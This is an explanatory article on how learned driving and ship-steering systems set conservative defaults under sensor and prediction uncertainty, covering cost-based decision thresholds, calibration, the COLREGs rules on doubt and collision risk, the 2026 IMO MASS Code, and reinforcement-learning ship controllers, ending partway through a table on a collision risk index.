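# Conservative defaults under uncertainty in learned navigation systems for cars and ships

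## What a conservative default is and where it sits in a learned controller

A conservative default is a rule for what a car or ship should assume or do when it is unclear whether a danger is present, and it favours avoiding harm. Such rules are older than automation. Under the international collision regulations at sea, an officer in doubt must assume that a risk of collision exists. Many cars and some ships now rely on learned controllers, which are driving or steering systems in which perception, prediction or planning is learned from data rather than programmed by hand. An officer usually knows when he is in doubt, but a learned controller has only numerical estimates of doubt, some of them wrong, so its designers have to decide in advance at what value it should act, and how.

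Suppose a car's radar detects something 20 metres ahead, but the camera shows almost nothing there. The radar may have picked up a motorcycle at dusk, or a metal plate lying flat on the road. If the car drives on and the motorcycle is there, the system has made a missed-hazard error by treating a real danger as absent. If the car brakes for the plate, it has responded to a danger that wasn't there, which is a false alarm, and the people in the car and behind it have to put up with a needless stop. A faint echo on a ship's radar creates the same problem, since it could be a small boat or a wave crest. As long as the sensor readings for real and spurious returns overlap, moving the cut-off between them reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

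Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, measured the trade-off between missed obstacles and false confirmations on a golf cart with a radar, a camera and a motor-driven brake. The radar finds an object, and software confirms it if the share of edge pixels in a small patch of the camera image around the radar return reaches a threshold. The first author labelled 317 frames by hand, about half of which contained a real obstacle. At a threshold of 2.5%, the check missed 1 obstacle and wrongly confirmed 80 empty patches. At 8%, which gave the best balance between the two error rates, it missed 29 and wrongly confirmed 24. The team used the 2.5% threshold on the cart. One golf cart and one labeller provide weak evidence about commercial cars. No part of this check is learned, but a neural network's confidence score needs the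 same kind of threshold.

### From sensor to steering

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual architecture as having four parts. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as pedestrian or truck. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the vehicle. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands for a car, or rudder and engine orders for a ship.

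Uncertainty arises mostly in perception and prediction. The planner has to act on it, but much of the information about it is lost before reaching the planner. Shah and colleagues remark that most autonomous vehicles run without representing this uncertainty, even where single modules produce very uncertain outputs. If the perception module gives a sensor return a 30% probability of being real, it may pass the return on as a solid object or drop it. In either case, the planner cannot tell that the detection was uncertain.

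In most systems that combine radar and camera, a neural network already detects objects. A newer approach trains perception, prediction and planning together. The "modular end-to-end" systems described in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) keep the intermediate stages but train them all toward one shared objective. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) justifies this by noting that a perception module trained for a good detection score may improve in ways that hardly help the planner. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that learned driving is replacing the hand-built pipeline as the industry's dominant strategy.

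Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a learned component that predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates trajectories for the company's driverless taxis. A separate onboard AI system then monitors every trajectory, and Waymo (2026) calls this independent check non-negotiable. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, justified the check by saying that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He was contrasting Waymo with competitors who rely on a single end-to-end model, so the company has a commercial interest in the point.

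How easily engineers can inspect and change a default depends on how much of the chain is learned. In a hand-written planner, the default is a line of code that an engineer can read and edit. Training a planner spreads the same tendency over a very large number of weights, so engineers can find out what the planner does when it is uncertain only by testing it, or they can put an explicit rule around it.

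### Four kinds of doubt

The radar return may not come from a real object. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) calls a detected object that may not exist a "phantom", and treats a vehicle that might emerge from just beyond the field of view as a related uncertainty. Phantoms are partly a result of design. Taş and Stiller write that software that merges data from several sensors reports false objects more often than it misses real ones, to avoid the severe consequences of a miss. A phantom's estimated probability of existence often drops sharply within half a second as new measurements come in, but by then a planner that treats all objects alike has already begun to brake or swerve.

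The system may detect an object without knowing what it is. Pedestrians, bicycles and trucks move differently, so a wrong label leads to a wrong forecast. Even with the right label, the object's next move may be uncertain. A driver waiting at a junction may pull out or stay, and a perfect view of the car does not reveal which. The system may also not be competent in the scene as a whole. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. A controller that has never encountered a fire may still drive past it, even if perception identifies every object correctly.

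Doubt about whether an object exists and what class it belongs to is normally expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and doubt about its position and speed as a continuous distribution, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) sets out. A network has no such standard output for doubt about its own competence. If it can only choose between "car" and "truck", it will divide its probability between those two even when the picture shows a fallen tree, and it may assign 99% to one of them.

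The source of the uncertainty also matters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness in the sensor or the world. For example, the driver at the junction may not have made up her mind, and more data on past drivers would not remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind to expect under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. Such differences arise because recording vehicles collect data in certain places and certain weather, so, as *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out, the data cannot cover every driving scene.

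*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for dealing with the kinds of events that a designer can foresee but whose timing is unknown, such as a car that may cut in. The review found methods with formal guarantees for physical hazards of this sort, but it found that developers still rely heavily on empirical testing for anomalies outside the training distribution.

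### The threshold for responding

How much doubt a controller can tolerate depends on what the doubt is about. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) contrasts slight pavement roughness, which affects only comfort, with a big pothole, which affects safety. Decision theory can express this tolerance as a threshold. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss from missing it and c the loss from a needless response.

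| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0 | c |
| Do not respond | L | 0 |

Responding costs something only if the danger is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Not responding has an expected cost of pL. Responding is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)c < pL.

Adding pc to both sides gives c < p(c + L), and therefore

p > c / (c + L).

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold for classifiers of any kind. If both errors are equally serious, the threshold is one half, the fixed cut-off that traditional classifiers use. If L is far larger than c, it is close to zero, and the best action can be the one that suits the less likely state. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats this possibility as the essence of cost-sensitive learning.

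Suppose that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless response, and that 1 in 1,000 of the ambiguous returns is real. The threshold for responding is then a probability of 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The actual probability, 0.1%, is ten times higher, so the car should respond to every such return. Over 1,000 returns, this policy produces 999 needless responses and a total harm of 999c, where c is the harm from one needless response. Ignoring every return produces one miss and a harm of 10,000c, about ten times as much. A high proportion of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that the default is badly set.

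The same pattern occurs in the body's defences. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers the decision to flee from a noise that a lion might have made, where fleeing uses 100 calories (c) and prevents a loss of 10,000 (L). Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%, and just above that level about 99 flights in 100 are false alarms. Nesse's threshold is c/L rather than c/(c + L) because fleeing uses the 100 calories whether or not the lion is there. When L is 10,000c, the difference between the two thresholds is negligible (1 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,001).

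By this calculation, the golf cart's threshold looks reasonable. Going from 8% to 2.5% saved 28 obstacles and added 56 wrong confirmations, so it was worthwhile if a miss did more than twice the harm of a wrong confirmation. But half of the labelled frames held an obstacle. If only 1 return in 1,000 were real and the error rates stayed the same, each obstacle saved would add about 2,000 false confirmations. That would still be worthwhile at L = 10,000c, provided that c really is small.

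### When the false alarm is itself dangerous

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) notes that a needless emergency stop can injure the people in the car and cause a collision with the vehicle behind. The expected harm from both should be included in c. Suppose that 1 needless hard stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, and that such a collision is a tenth as bad as a miss, or 1,000 times the original c. This adds 10c to the expected harm of every needless stop, for a total of 11c. The threshold for braking hard rises to 11/10,011, or about 1 in 910. A return with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real falls just below it, so the car should no longer brake hard.

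Makers of automatic emergency braking have reasoned in much this way, according to *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a paper from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems. It says that emergency braking comes abruptly in the last seconds, so a car behind may run into the braking car. Makers therefore tune these systems for extremely few false alarms and accept more missed hazards. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulation results for a setting of this type. Its last-resort brake fired in 799 of 71,497 crossing encounters that needed no braking (about 1.1%) and failed to fire in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that it could have avoided (about 24%). The 24% is the miss rate of this brake alone, not of the whole car, because the design expects the main driving system to deal first with crossings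 that stay visible for several scans.

A designer can also lower c by choosing a gentler response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose braking that starts earlier and builds up gradually, so that a false alarm doesn't jolt anyone and the system can use a lower threshold. Their figure of roughly 99% fewer front-to-rear crashes is an estimate, not a trial result. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) treats the train's horn and brake separately for a similar reason. It cites a proposed limit of one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, because a stopped train causes jams on the line. It would allow many more false alarms for the horn, limited by what people living beside the track will tolerate. The same ambiguous return may justify sounding the horn or easing off the throttle, but not a full stop.

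The severity of a missed or false detection depends on the traffic situation. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores perception errors by the manoeuvre they would force. In one recorded scene, the perception system missed a car ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding the car by braking would have required decelerating at 10 m/s², the top of the scale, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided it. A false object in the same scene would have required only moderate braking in any one frame, but it persisted for 24 frames and so got the highest score for accumulated disruption.

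### When the stated probability is wrong

The threshold is reliable only if p is well calibrated, meaning that a model's predicted probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Testers check calibration by sorting detections into bins by confidence. Of all the objects a detector reports with 80 to 90% confidence, between 80 and 90% should exist. For conservative defaults, the problem is calibration at very low probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the car will ignore returns that it should respond to. Testers need thousands of such returns, with the truth known for each, to detect the error.

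Real dangers are rare, so engineers often train a model on a set in which real and spurious cases are about equally frequent. The model's probabilities then fit that set rather than the road. This is a common source of miscalibration, and Elkan proved that it can be corrected exactly if only the base rate has changed and real and spurious cases each look as they did before. The correction divides the model's odds, p/(1 − p), by the odds of danger in the training set and multiplies the result by the odds on the road. For example, suppose a model trained on a half-and-half set gives a return a 90% probability of being real, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a road where 1 return in 1,000 is real, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%, which is still far above the threshold of 0.01%.

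Elkan's condition fails in snow or glare because the obstacles themselves look different, and no formula of this kind then restores the right number. An experiment by Shah and colleagues, in simulated traffic from the nuPlan benchmark, gives no support to the idea that it is always safer to have the system overstate its uncertainty across the board instead. Their planner keeps the car out of a zone around each road user's predicted position, and the zone grows with the stated uncertainty, which they multiplied by factors from 1/4 to 5. With the better of two prediction models, the overall driving score was 0.73 at the original setting, 0.77 when they cut the uncertainty to a third, and 0.64 when they multiplied it by five. Cutting it to a quarter gave more progress along the route but shortened the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Exaggerating the uncertainty also shortened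 it, to between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds. The standard errors were around 0.7 or 0.8 seconds, so these differences in time to collision may be due to chance.

### Four places for a default

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) sorts methods for handling uncertainty by purpose. Some prevent uncertainty, for instance by restricting where a vehicle operates. Others remove it through testing and updates, tolerate it through redundancy, or estimate what remains. Designers must also choose among four locations in the controller for a default.

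The perception threshold determines which sensor returns count as objects. It is a single number that anyone can inspect, as on the golf cart. If it is too high, perception drops real objects that no later part of the system can recover. A low threshold lets through phantom objects, which the planner then has to plan around.

A default can also enter through the training objective or the planning cost. Ling and Sheng describe building the ratio of c to L into training by giving dangerous examples more weight or by discarding harmless ones in proportion. At L = 10,000c, discarding would leave 1 harmless example in 10,000. Elkan doubted that such rebalancing changes much for decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, the methods he examined, and advised learning from the unaltered data and applying the threshold afterwards. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated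 Driving?* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a simulated driving agent receives four yes-or-no signals about uncertain perception as part of its input.

Taş and Stiller's method computes two plans for an object that may not exist, one that ignores it and one that yields to it. The two plans must share the same initial stretch, and the method weights each plan by the object's probability of existing and the detector's error rates. The car therefore slows gently for a doubtful object and avoids braking harshly for one that turns out not to exist. Whatever the probability, the car must be able to stop completely before reaching the object. Their paper includes the mathematics but no driving trials.

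A safety filter outside the learned controller can check each proposed action and replace any that may lead to harm. Waymo's validation layer and the last-resort brake both work this way. Engineers can write down such a default explicitly even if they cannot interpret the planner's weights. But a filter with its own perception also produces its own false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several architectures in a test where only the second, safety-related channel detected an object that wasn't there. Two designs that enforced a fixed intervention braked severely and became less available for driving, while the design without a second channel was unaffected.

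A conservative default can also be set in the system's limits of operation, the level furthest from any single sensor return. An operational design domain lists the roads, speeds, weather or waters in which a system may run. Outside it, the system must not start, or must switch to a fallback such as stopping, pulling over or asking a human. Doubt about the system's competence is best handled here, because a rule against driving in thick fog can be applied without estimating a probability for any particular object. The system still has to detect thick fog, and its detector will sometimes miss fog or raise false alarms.

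## The doubt rule in the collision regulations at sea

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs) set the traffic rules for vessels of every size on the high seas. Rule 7(a) requires every vessel to use all available means suited to the conditions to determine whether a risk of collision exists. It ends with the conservative default, which the study guide *Rule 7* reproduces from the US Coast Guard's 2024 text: "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." An officer on watch who is in doubt must therefore act as the regulations would require if the risk were obvious, even if he does not believe a collision is likely.

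Rule 7(c) forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar. An officer who has seen a faint echo on two radar sweeps may not conclude that it will pass clear. Two sweeps are also too few to show which way the echo is moving, so a turn away from its supposed course would rest on an assumption too. The default therefore does not excuse the officer from looking further, and Rule 7(b) calls for scanning at long range and plotting the echo, which means recording its position at intervals and working out its motion.

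Rule 7(d) includes a test that needs no radar. A risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, because two ships that get closer while the direction between them stays the same will eventually meet. A risk may remain even when the bearing changes, if the other vessel is very large, is towing, or is at close range. For example, a tug's bearing may change steadily while the barge behind it stays on a collision course.

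### Predicting how close two ships will pass

Officers and computers usually judge the risk from the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance two vessels will reach if both hold course and speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. The time to the closest point of approach is

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance at that time is

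CPA = |r + v TCPA|.

The dot product r · v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. It is negative while the ships are approaching, which makes TCPA positive.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Its radar shows a second ship 4 nautical miles to the east and 7.5 to the north, heading west at 9 knots. Relative to the first ship, the second is moving 9 knots west and 12 knots south, which gives a relative speed of 15 knots. The dot product of the second ship's relative position and velocity is 4 × (−9) + 7.5 × (−12) = −126. Dividing 126 by the square of the relative speed, 225, gives a time to closest point of approach (TCPA) of 0.56 hours, or about 34 minutes. By then the second ship will have crossed ahead of the first and be 1.04 miles to its west and 0.78 miles to its north, so the distance at the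 closest point of approach (CPA) is 1.3 miles.

The COLREGs give no figure for a safe passing distance. If the master wants at least 1.0 mile, a point estimate of 1.3 miles shows no risk. But suppose the error in that estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 miles, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about 2.7 degrees in the direction of the relative motion. The required distance is then (1.3 − 1.0)/0.4 = 0.75 standard deviations below the estimate, and the chance of passing closer than 1.0 mile is about 23%. A controller that only compares 1.3 with 1.0 does not account for this chance.

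Compass bearings can also be ambiguous. The bearing of the westbound ship changes from 28 to 26 degrees in the first six minutes, and two officers could reasonably disagree about whether that change is appreciable.

The probability also depends on which event it refers to. In the same example, the chance of passing within 0.1 miles, close enough to put large ships in serious danger, is about 0.1%. A designer will therefore find hardly any doubt if risk means a near-certain collision, but plenty if it means passing inside the master's limit.

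Some of the doubt goes away with time. After 17 minutes the ships have covered half the relative distance. If the predicted CPA is still 1.3 miles and the error in direction is unchanged, its standard deviation has halved to 0.2 miles and the chance of passing too close has fallen to about 7%. But if the ships do turn out to be passing too close, there is only half as much time left to get clear.

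### What each ship must do

When two power-driven vessels in sight of each other cross with a risk of collision, Rule 15 requires the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way. Here that is the northbound ship, and Rule 16 requires this give-way vessel to act early and substantially. The westbound ship is the stand-on vessel, which Rule 17 at first requires to hold its course and speed. If the two ships have equally good measurements, both calculate a CPA of 1.3 miles and a 23% chance of passing too close. Both officers must then deem a risk to exist, and these duties apply.

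Turning away from a possible collision may be more dangerous than holding course, even though it looks more conservative. If the northbound ship turns 30 degrees to starboard and the westbound ship holds its course, the CPA rises from 1.3 to 3.9 miles. But if the westbound ship also tries to be careful and turns 60 degrees to port to pass behind the other, the CPA falls to 0.3 miles. Either turn would have been safe if the other ship had held its course. A controller that always turned away when in doubt would break the law whenever its ship was the stand-on vessel, and would make its movements hard to predict for the ship that is supposed to avoid it.

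The duty to hold on is temporary. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and must do so once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. In a crossing, the stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side if circumstances allow, which rules out most turns like the one in the example. Rule 34(d) provides a less drastic response for an officer who only doubts whether the other ship is doing enough, which is to sound at least five short and rapid blasts on the whistle. The threshold for this signal can be much lower than for a manoeuvre.

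Two more clauses deal with doubt about the type of encounter. One of them, Rule 13(c), covers overtaking. A vessel is overtaking, and must keep clear, if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line across the other's middle. An officer who is in any doubt must assume that his vessel is overtaking. The rule matters when a ship approaches from behind and to the other's right, because it must give way if it is overtaking but is the stand-on vessel if it is crossing. An error of a few degrees could otherwise reverse the roles. A ship approaching from behind and to the left must give way in either case.

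Rule 14 covers power-driven vessels that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses with a risk of collision. Both must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side, and under Rule 14(c) an officer in any doubt about whether the rule applies must assume that it does. The clause works because the two turns are compatible, but it can cause trouble if only one officer is in doubt. For example, two ships that would have passed half a mile apart, starboard side to starboard side, come closer if one turns to starboard across the other's path.

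### Slowing down and fog

Rule 6 applies even before another vessel appears. Every vessel must always proceed at a safe speed, at which it can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within a distance suited to the conditions. In choosing that speed, the officer must consider factors including visibility, traffic density and the ship's stopping distance. An officer using radar must also allow for small vessels, ice and floating objects that the radar may not detect at an adequate range. Rule 6 thus requires a response to dangers that have produced no sensor return, and a threshold on detections cannot provide one.

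Once there is a contact, Rule 8(e) requires a vessel to slow down, stop or reverse its engines if necessary to avoid a collision or to allow more time to assess the situation. Slowing down usually helps, but it also changes how close the ships pass. In the example, slowing from 12 to 8 knots raises the CPA from 1.3 to 2.9 miles, because the westbound ship was already going to cross ahead. If the westbound ship instead started 5 miles to the east and 4.5 miles to the north, it would pass astern, again at 1.3 miles, but slowing to 8 knots would reduce the CPA to about 80 metres. These figures are for an instant change of speed, which no large ship can manage, but they show that a controller has to recalculate the encounter before it slows. Rule 8(d) accordingly requires the officer to keep checking the effect of the action until the other vessel is past and clear.

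The roles of give-way and stand-on vessel apply only when the vessels are in sight of one another. In fog and other restricted visibility, Rule 19 applies instead, and no vessel has a duty to keep its course and speed. An officer who detects another vessel by radar alone must determine whether a close-quarters situation or a risk of collision is developing, and if so take avoiding action in ample time. So far as possible, the officer should not turn to port for a vessel ahead of the beam (the line across the middle of the officer's own ship), unless overtaking it, or turn towards a vessel on or behind that line.

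Rule 19(e) contains another default. An officer who hears a fog signal apparently from ahead of the beam must reduce to the lowest speed at which the ship still steers, unless he has determined that no risk of collision exists. As in Rule 7(a), doubt is treated as risk, but Rule 19(e) also specifies the response. Because the applicable rules depend on whether ships are in sight of one another, an automatic ship must determine this before it can respond correctly to doubt. The COLREGs, which date from 1972, define vessels as in sight only when one can be observed visually from the other, and leave open whether detection by a camera and a neural network counts.

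### How much doubt is enough

Read literally, "any doubt" sets the threshold for collision risk at a probability of zero. An officer can sometimes say that he has no doubt, but a model with normally distributed errors never returns a probability of exactly zero. A designer therefore needs a threshold above zero, because otherwise the controller would find a risk of collision with every approaching ship within range. In busy water it would soon be the give-way vessel for one ship and the stand-on vessel for another, and would have to turn and hold course at the same time.

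The table shows how much the choice of number matters when the master requires 1.0 mile. Each entry is the smallest predicted CPA at which the controller may treat the other ship as clear.

| Chance of passing too close that the controller tolerates | Standard deviation 0.4 miles | Standard deviation 0.2 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.51 miles | 1.26 miles |
| 5% | 1.66 miles | 1.33 miles |
| 1% | 1.93 miles | 1.47 miles |
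| 0.1% | 2.24 miles | 1.62 miles |

A limit of 2.24 miles is easy to keep in the open ocean, but it could make a crowded strait impassable. Better sensors reduce the extra distance, so part of the default's drawback comes from poor measurement. The entries are also reliable only if the errors follow the assumed normal distribution. The other ship may turn without warning, and a standard deviation based on radar error alone does not account for that.

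By the threshold from the previous section, c/(c + L), a manoeuvre is worthwhile at 23% if passing too close does more than about 3.4 times the harm of a needless manoeuvre. For a give-way vessel with open water to starboard, a needless turn wastes only a few minutes and some fuel, so 23% easily justifies turning. For a stand-on vessel, the harm c includes the chance of spoiling the other ship's manoeuvre, so the same 23% may not justify a turn. The result is similar under the law, but there the crew first decides whether risk exists and then follows the duty for their vessel's role. A controller that merges these steps into one calculation may hold course or turn when Rule 17 does not permit it.

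Lawyers generally don't use a numerical threshold to decide when the collision regulations apply. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the collision of the tanker *Alexandra 1* and the container ship *Ever Smart* off Dubai. It held that the crossing rules can apply even if the give-way vessel is on an erratic course, provided that a steady bearing between the ships is reasonably apparent to those navigating them. The test is what a competent person on the bridge should have noticed, and a court applies it afterwards with the full record of the encounter, while a controller has to apply its own test during the encounter.

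Engineers have mostly implemented the doubt rule with fixed limits. A ship's radar plotting aid sounds an alarm when CPA and TCPA both fall below values set by the officer, and many automatic collision-avoidance systems use the same pair of limits. Ship controllers trained by reinforcement learning may instead have the rules encoded as terms in a numerical reward. A fixed limit is easy to inspect, but it treats a CPA of 1.3 miles the same whether it is measured well or badly. To satisfy Rule 7(a), the limit must widen as the measurement error grows.

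### Can good seamanship be coded?

The common legal objection to coding the COLREGs is that much of their content lies outside the rules that name angles and sides. Rule 2(a) holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. No list of these precautions could be complete, because ordinary practice covers what competent mariners would do in situations the drafters had not imagined. Terms such as "ample time", "safe speed" and "appreciably" raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Rule 2(b) also allows departures from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

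The regulations are deliberately vague because they govern both a ten-metre yacht and a 400-metre container ship, and no single safe distance would suit both. A designer can answer that he needs figures only for one ship in stated waters. People could dispute those figures before an accident, whereas an officer's sense of ample time shows only in what he does. This reply is fairly strong for passing distances and speeds, but weaker for Rule 2(b), because a controller would have to detect when its own rules no longer fit the situation.

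A controller trained on recordings of human traffic learns what ships commonly do, but in law "ordinary practice" means the practice of careful mariners, and a widespread habit can still be negligent. If most ships in a strait pass each other too closely, a controller trained on their tracks will do so too, and it will show little uncertainty because the training data are consistent.

### The MASS Code of 2026

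In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, annexed to resolution MSC.595(111). The code applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if people are on board, but excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. It sets goals rather than technical specifications and is meant to be neutral between technologies, so it has no separate chapter on machine learning.

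The chapter on navigation requires compliance with the COLREGs. An autonomous navigation system should continuously monitor its surroundings, predict how the situation will develop, and be able to take COLREG-compliant action to prevent collisions. It should decide to change course or speed in good time, based on an assessment of the risk, and the action should not create another situation with intolerable risk. People must be able to override the system immediately by simple, independent means. If it fails, the ship should still be able to operate safely by other means.

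IMO asks that software have an explicit operational design domain, perform consistently, be tested throughout its life, and make decisions in a transparent and explainable way. The last requirement is the hardest for a learned controller to meet, because an inspector cannot read its defaults directly. The Code does not specify how much explanation is enough.

Each autonomous system has its own limits of operation, called its operational design domain, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope" that covers, among other things, the geographic area, the weather and the traffic. A model document attached to the Code suggests limits on visibility and on the number of ships within six nautical miles. A system that leaves its domain puts the ship in a "degraded state", which is acceptable as long as the ship stays within its envelope. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a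 predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment, and it should be able to notify its operators. If that fails, contingency plans apply.

Fallback states need careful thought at sea. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so a stand-on vessel that stops as its fallback may surprise a give-way vessel that has already planned its turn expecting the other to hold its course and speed. IMO leaves such conflicts to the risk assessment, which may require more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time.

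The Code has no provision on doubt itself. Rule 7(a) still applies, because the navigation chapter incorporates the COLREGs as a whole, but the Code does not translate "any doubt" into a probability or a distance. Under the nearest provision, a system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design domain. This covers doubt about the system's competence, such as in fog beyond the permitted limit, but not a 23% chance of passing too close in clear weather. The Code also requires avoiding action to be based on a risk assessment, but a controller that ignores measurement error could still claim to meet that requirement. The Code gives no figure for "intolerable risk", which it defines as a level of risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

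The threshold therefore has to come from the approval process. The applicant and the ship's flag state agree on the evaluation criteria, and the benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Two flag states could accept different thresholds for the same controller. The process runs from preliminary design through testing to final approval and operation. The test plan should take account of high-risk functions, fallback states, system faults, and incorrect or unexpected inputs. Simulation may be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale trials. Software updates that may affect a system's stability can require an additional survey, and this would presumably cover a retrained network.

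A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whether on board or ashore, and crew or remote operators should always be prepared to take over. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between this oversight and the definition of autonomous functions as working without human intervention. She was working from a draft, but the adopted text keeps both elements. A function can run without intervention while somebody stands ready to intervene, so the contradiction is milder than it appears. Her practical question still matters, because a system that passes every doubtful encounter to a person is autonomous only in the easy cases. Under the Code, the person taking over should have "ample time", which somebody will also have to define in minutes.

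Governments knew they were leaving matters open. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records general support for finishing the voluntary text, along with calls to keep people central and avoid barriers where the technology is still developing. The committee postponed a Saudi proposal on how humans and automation interact to an "experience-building phase", in which states will try out the Code. That phase would also be a good time to compare how different ships handle doubt.

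The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but no state has to apply it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version is planned for 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The committee is due to re-establish its working group in December 2026 to draw up a framework for the experience-building phase. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) dates the meeting 14 to 18 December, so there are no results yet. The treaty amendments it lists for adoption do not include the new chapter that would make the Code binding.

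## Ship controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The MASS Code leaves the acceptable level of uncertainty for an autonomous ship to the approval process. Researchers who train ship controllers have had to choose a level in practice, because a learning program requires numerical values. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a simulated ship (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts a neural network to favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The designer sets how many points each outcome is worth rather than telling the agent how to handle an encounter.

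Four controllers published between 2021 and 2024 show what happened to the doubt rule in reinforcement learning. An agent can learn to respond to doubt about its sensor readings or another ship's intentions only if the designer represents some of that doubt in the agent's input or training.

### What the agent observes

*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller trained to follow a planned path while avoiding land and other ships. The controller operates a simulated CyberShip II, a 1:70 scale replica of a supply ship, on a calm sea without wind or current. At each time step it receives six numbers about the ship's own motion: its forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn and distance from the path, and two measures of how far its heading differs from the path ahead.

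Simulated rangefinders measure the distance to obstacles in all directions, up to 1,500 metres. Training stalled when the network received every reading separately, so the team grouped the sensors into sectors, narrower ahead than astern. For each sector, the software works out how far the ship could go before the gaps between obstacles become too narrow for it. It then converts this distance d, in metres, into a "closeness" of

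1 − log(d + 1) / log(1,501),

which is 0 at the edge of the range and 1 on contact. The logarithm gives more weight to differences at short range. Going from 100 metres to 10 raises the closeness from 0.37 to 0.67, while going from 600 to 510 raises it only from 0.13 to 0.15.

A small boat with plenty of room beside it may not affect this number. The agent therefore also receives the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle in each sector, which the program reads directly from the simulator. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a real ship would have to estimate these velocities from uncertain sensor data, and leave that to future research. Both velocity components are zero when a sector contains no moving obstacle, so a small boat that the sensors missed would give the network the same input as open water.

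Even in simulation, the agent's inputs do not show how large a ship is or whether a sector contains two ships, and no input measures how much information is missing. The agent outputs two numbers, a forward thrust and a turning force, so it can slow down as well as turn.

### The collision risk index

Larsen's team considered the COLREGs too ambiguous to program directly and used collision risk as a substitute. A collision risk index is a score from 0 to 1 that combines several signs of danger. An older method draws a safety zone around a ship and treats any entry into it as a risk, whereas an index rises gradually. Their index is

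max(0, 0.3 √(u₁u₂) + 0.3 u₃ + 0.2 u₄ + 0.2 u₅),

where u₁ depends on the CPA and u₂ on the time left until then (TCPA). The other three factors are the present distance, the bearing and the direction of approach.

| Part of the index | Weight | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA and TCPA together | 0.3 | The ships will soon pass within 320 metres | The ships will pass at least 1,500 metres apart |
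| Present distance | 0.3 | Within 8 ship lengths | Beyond 18 ship lengths |
| Bearing of the other ship | 0.2 | Between 22.5° to port and 45° to starboard | 90° to port, or directly astern |
| Direction of approach | 0.2 | The other ship is heading straight for the agent | The other ship is heading straight away (the value is negative) |

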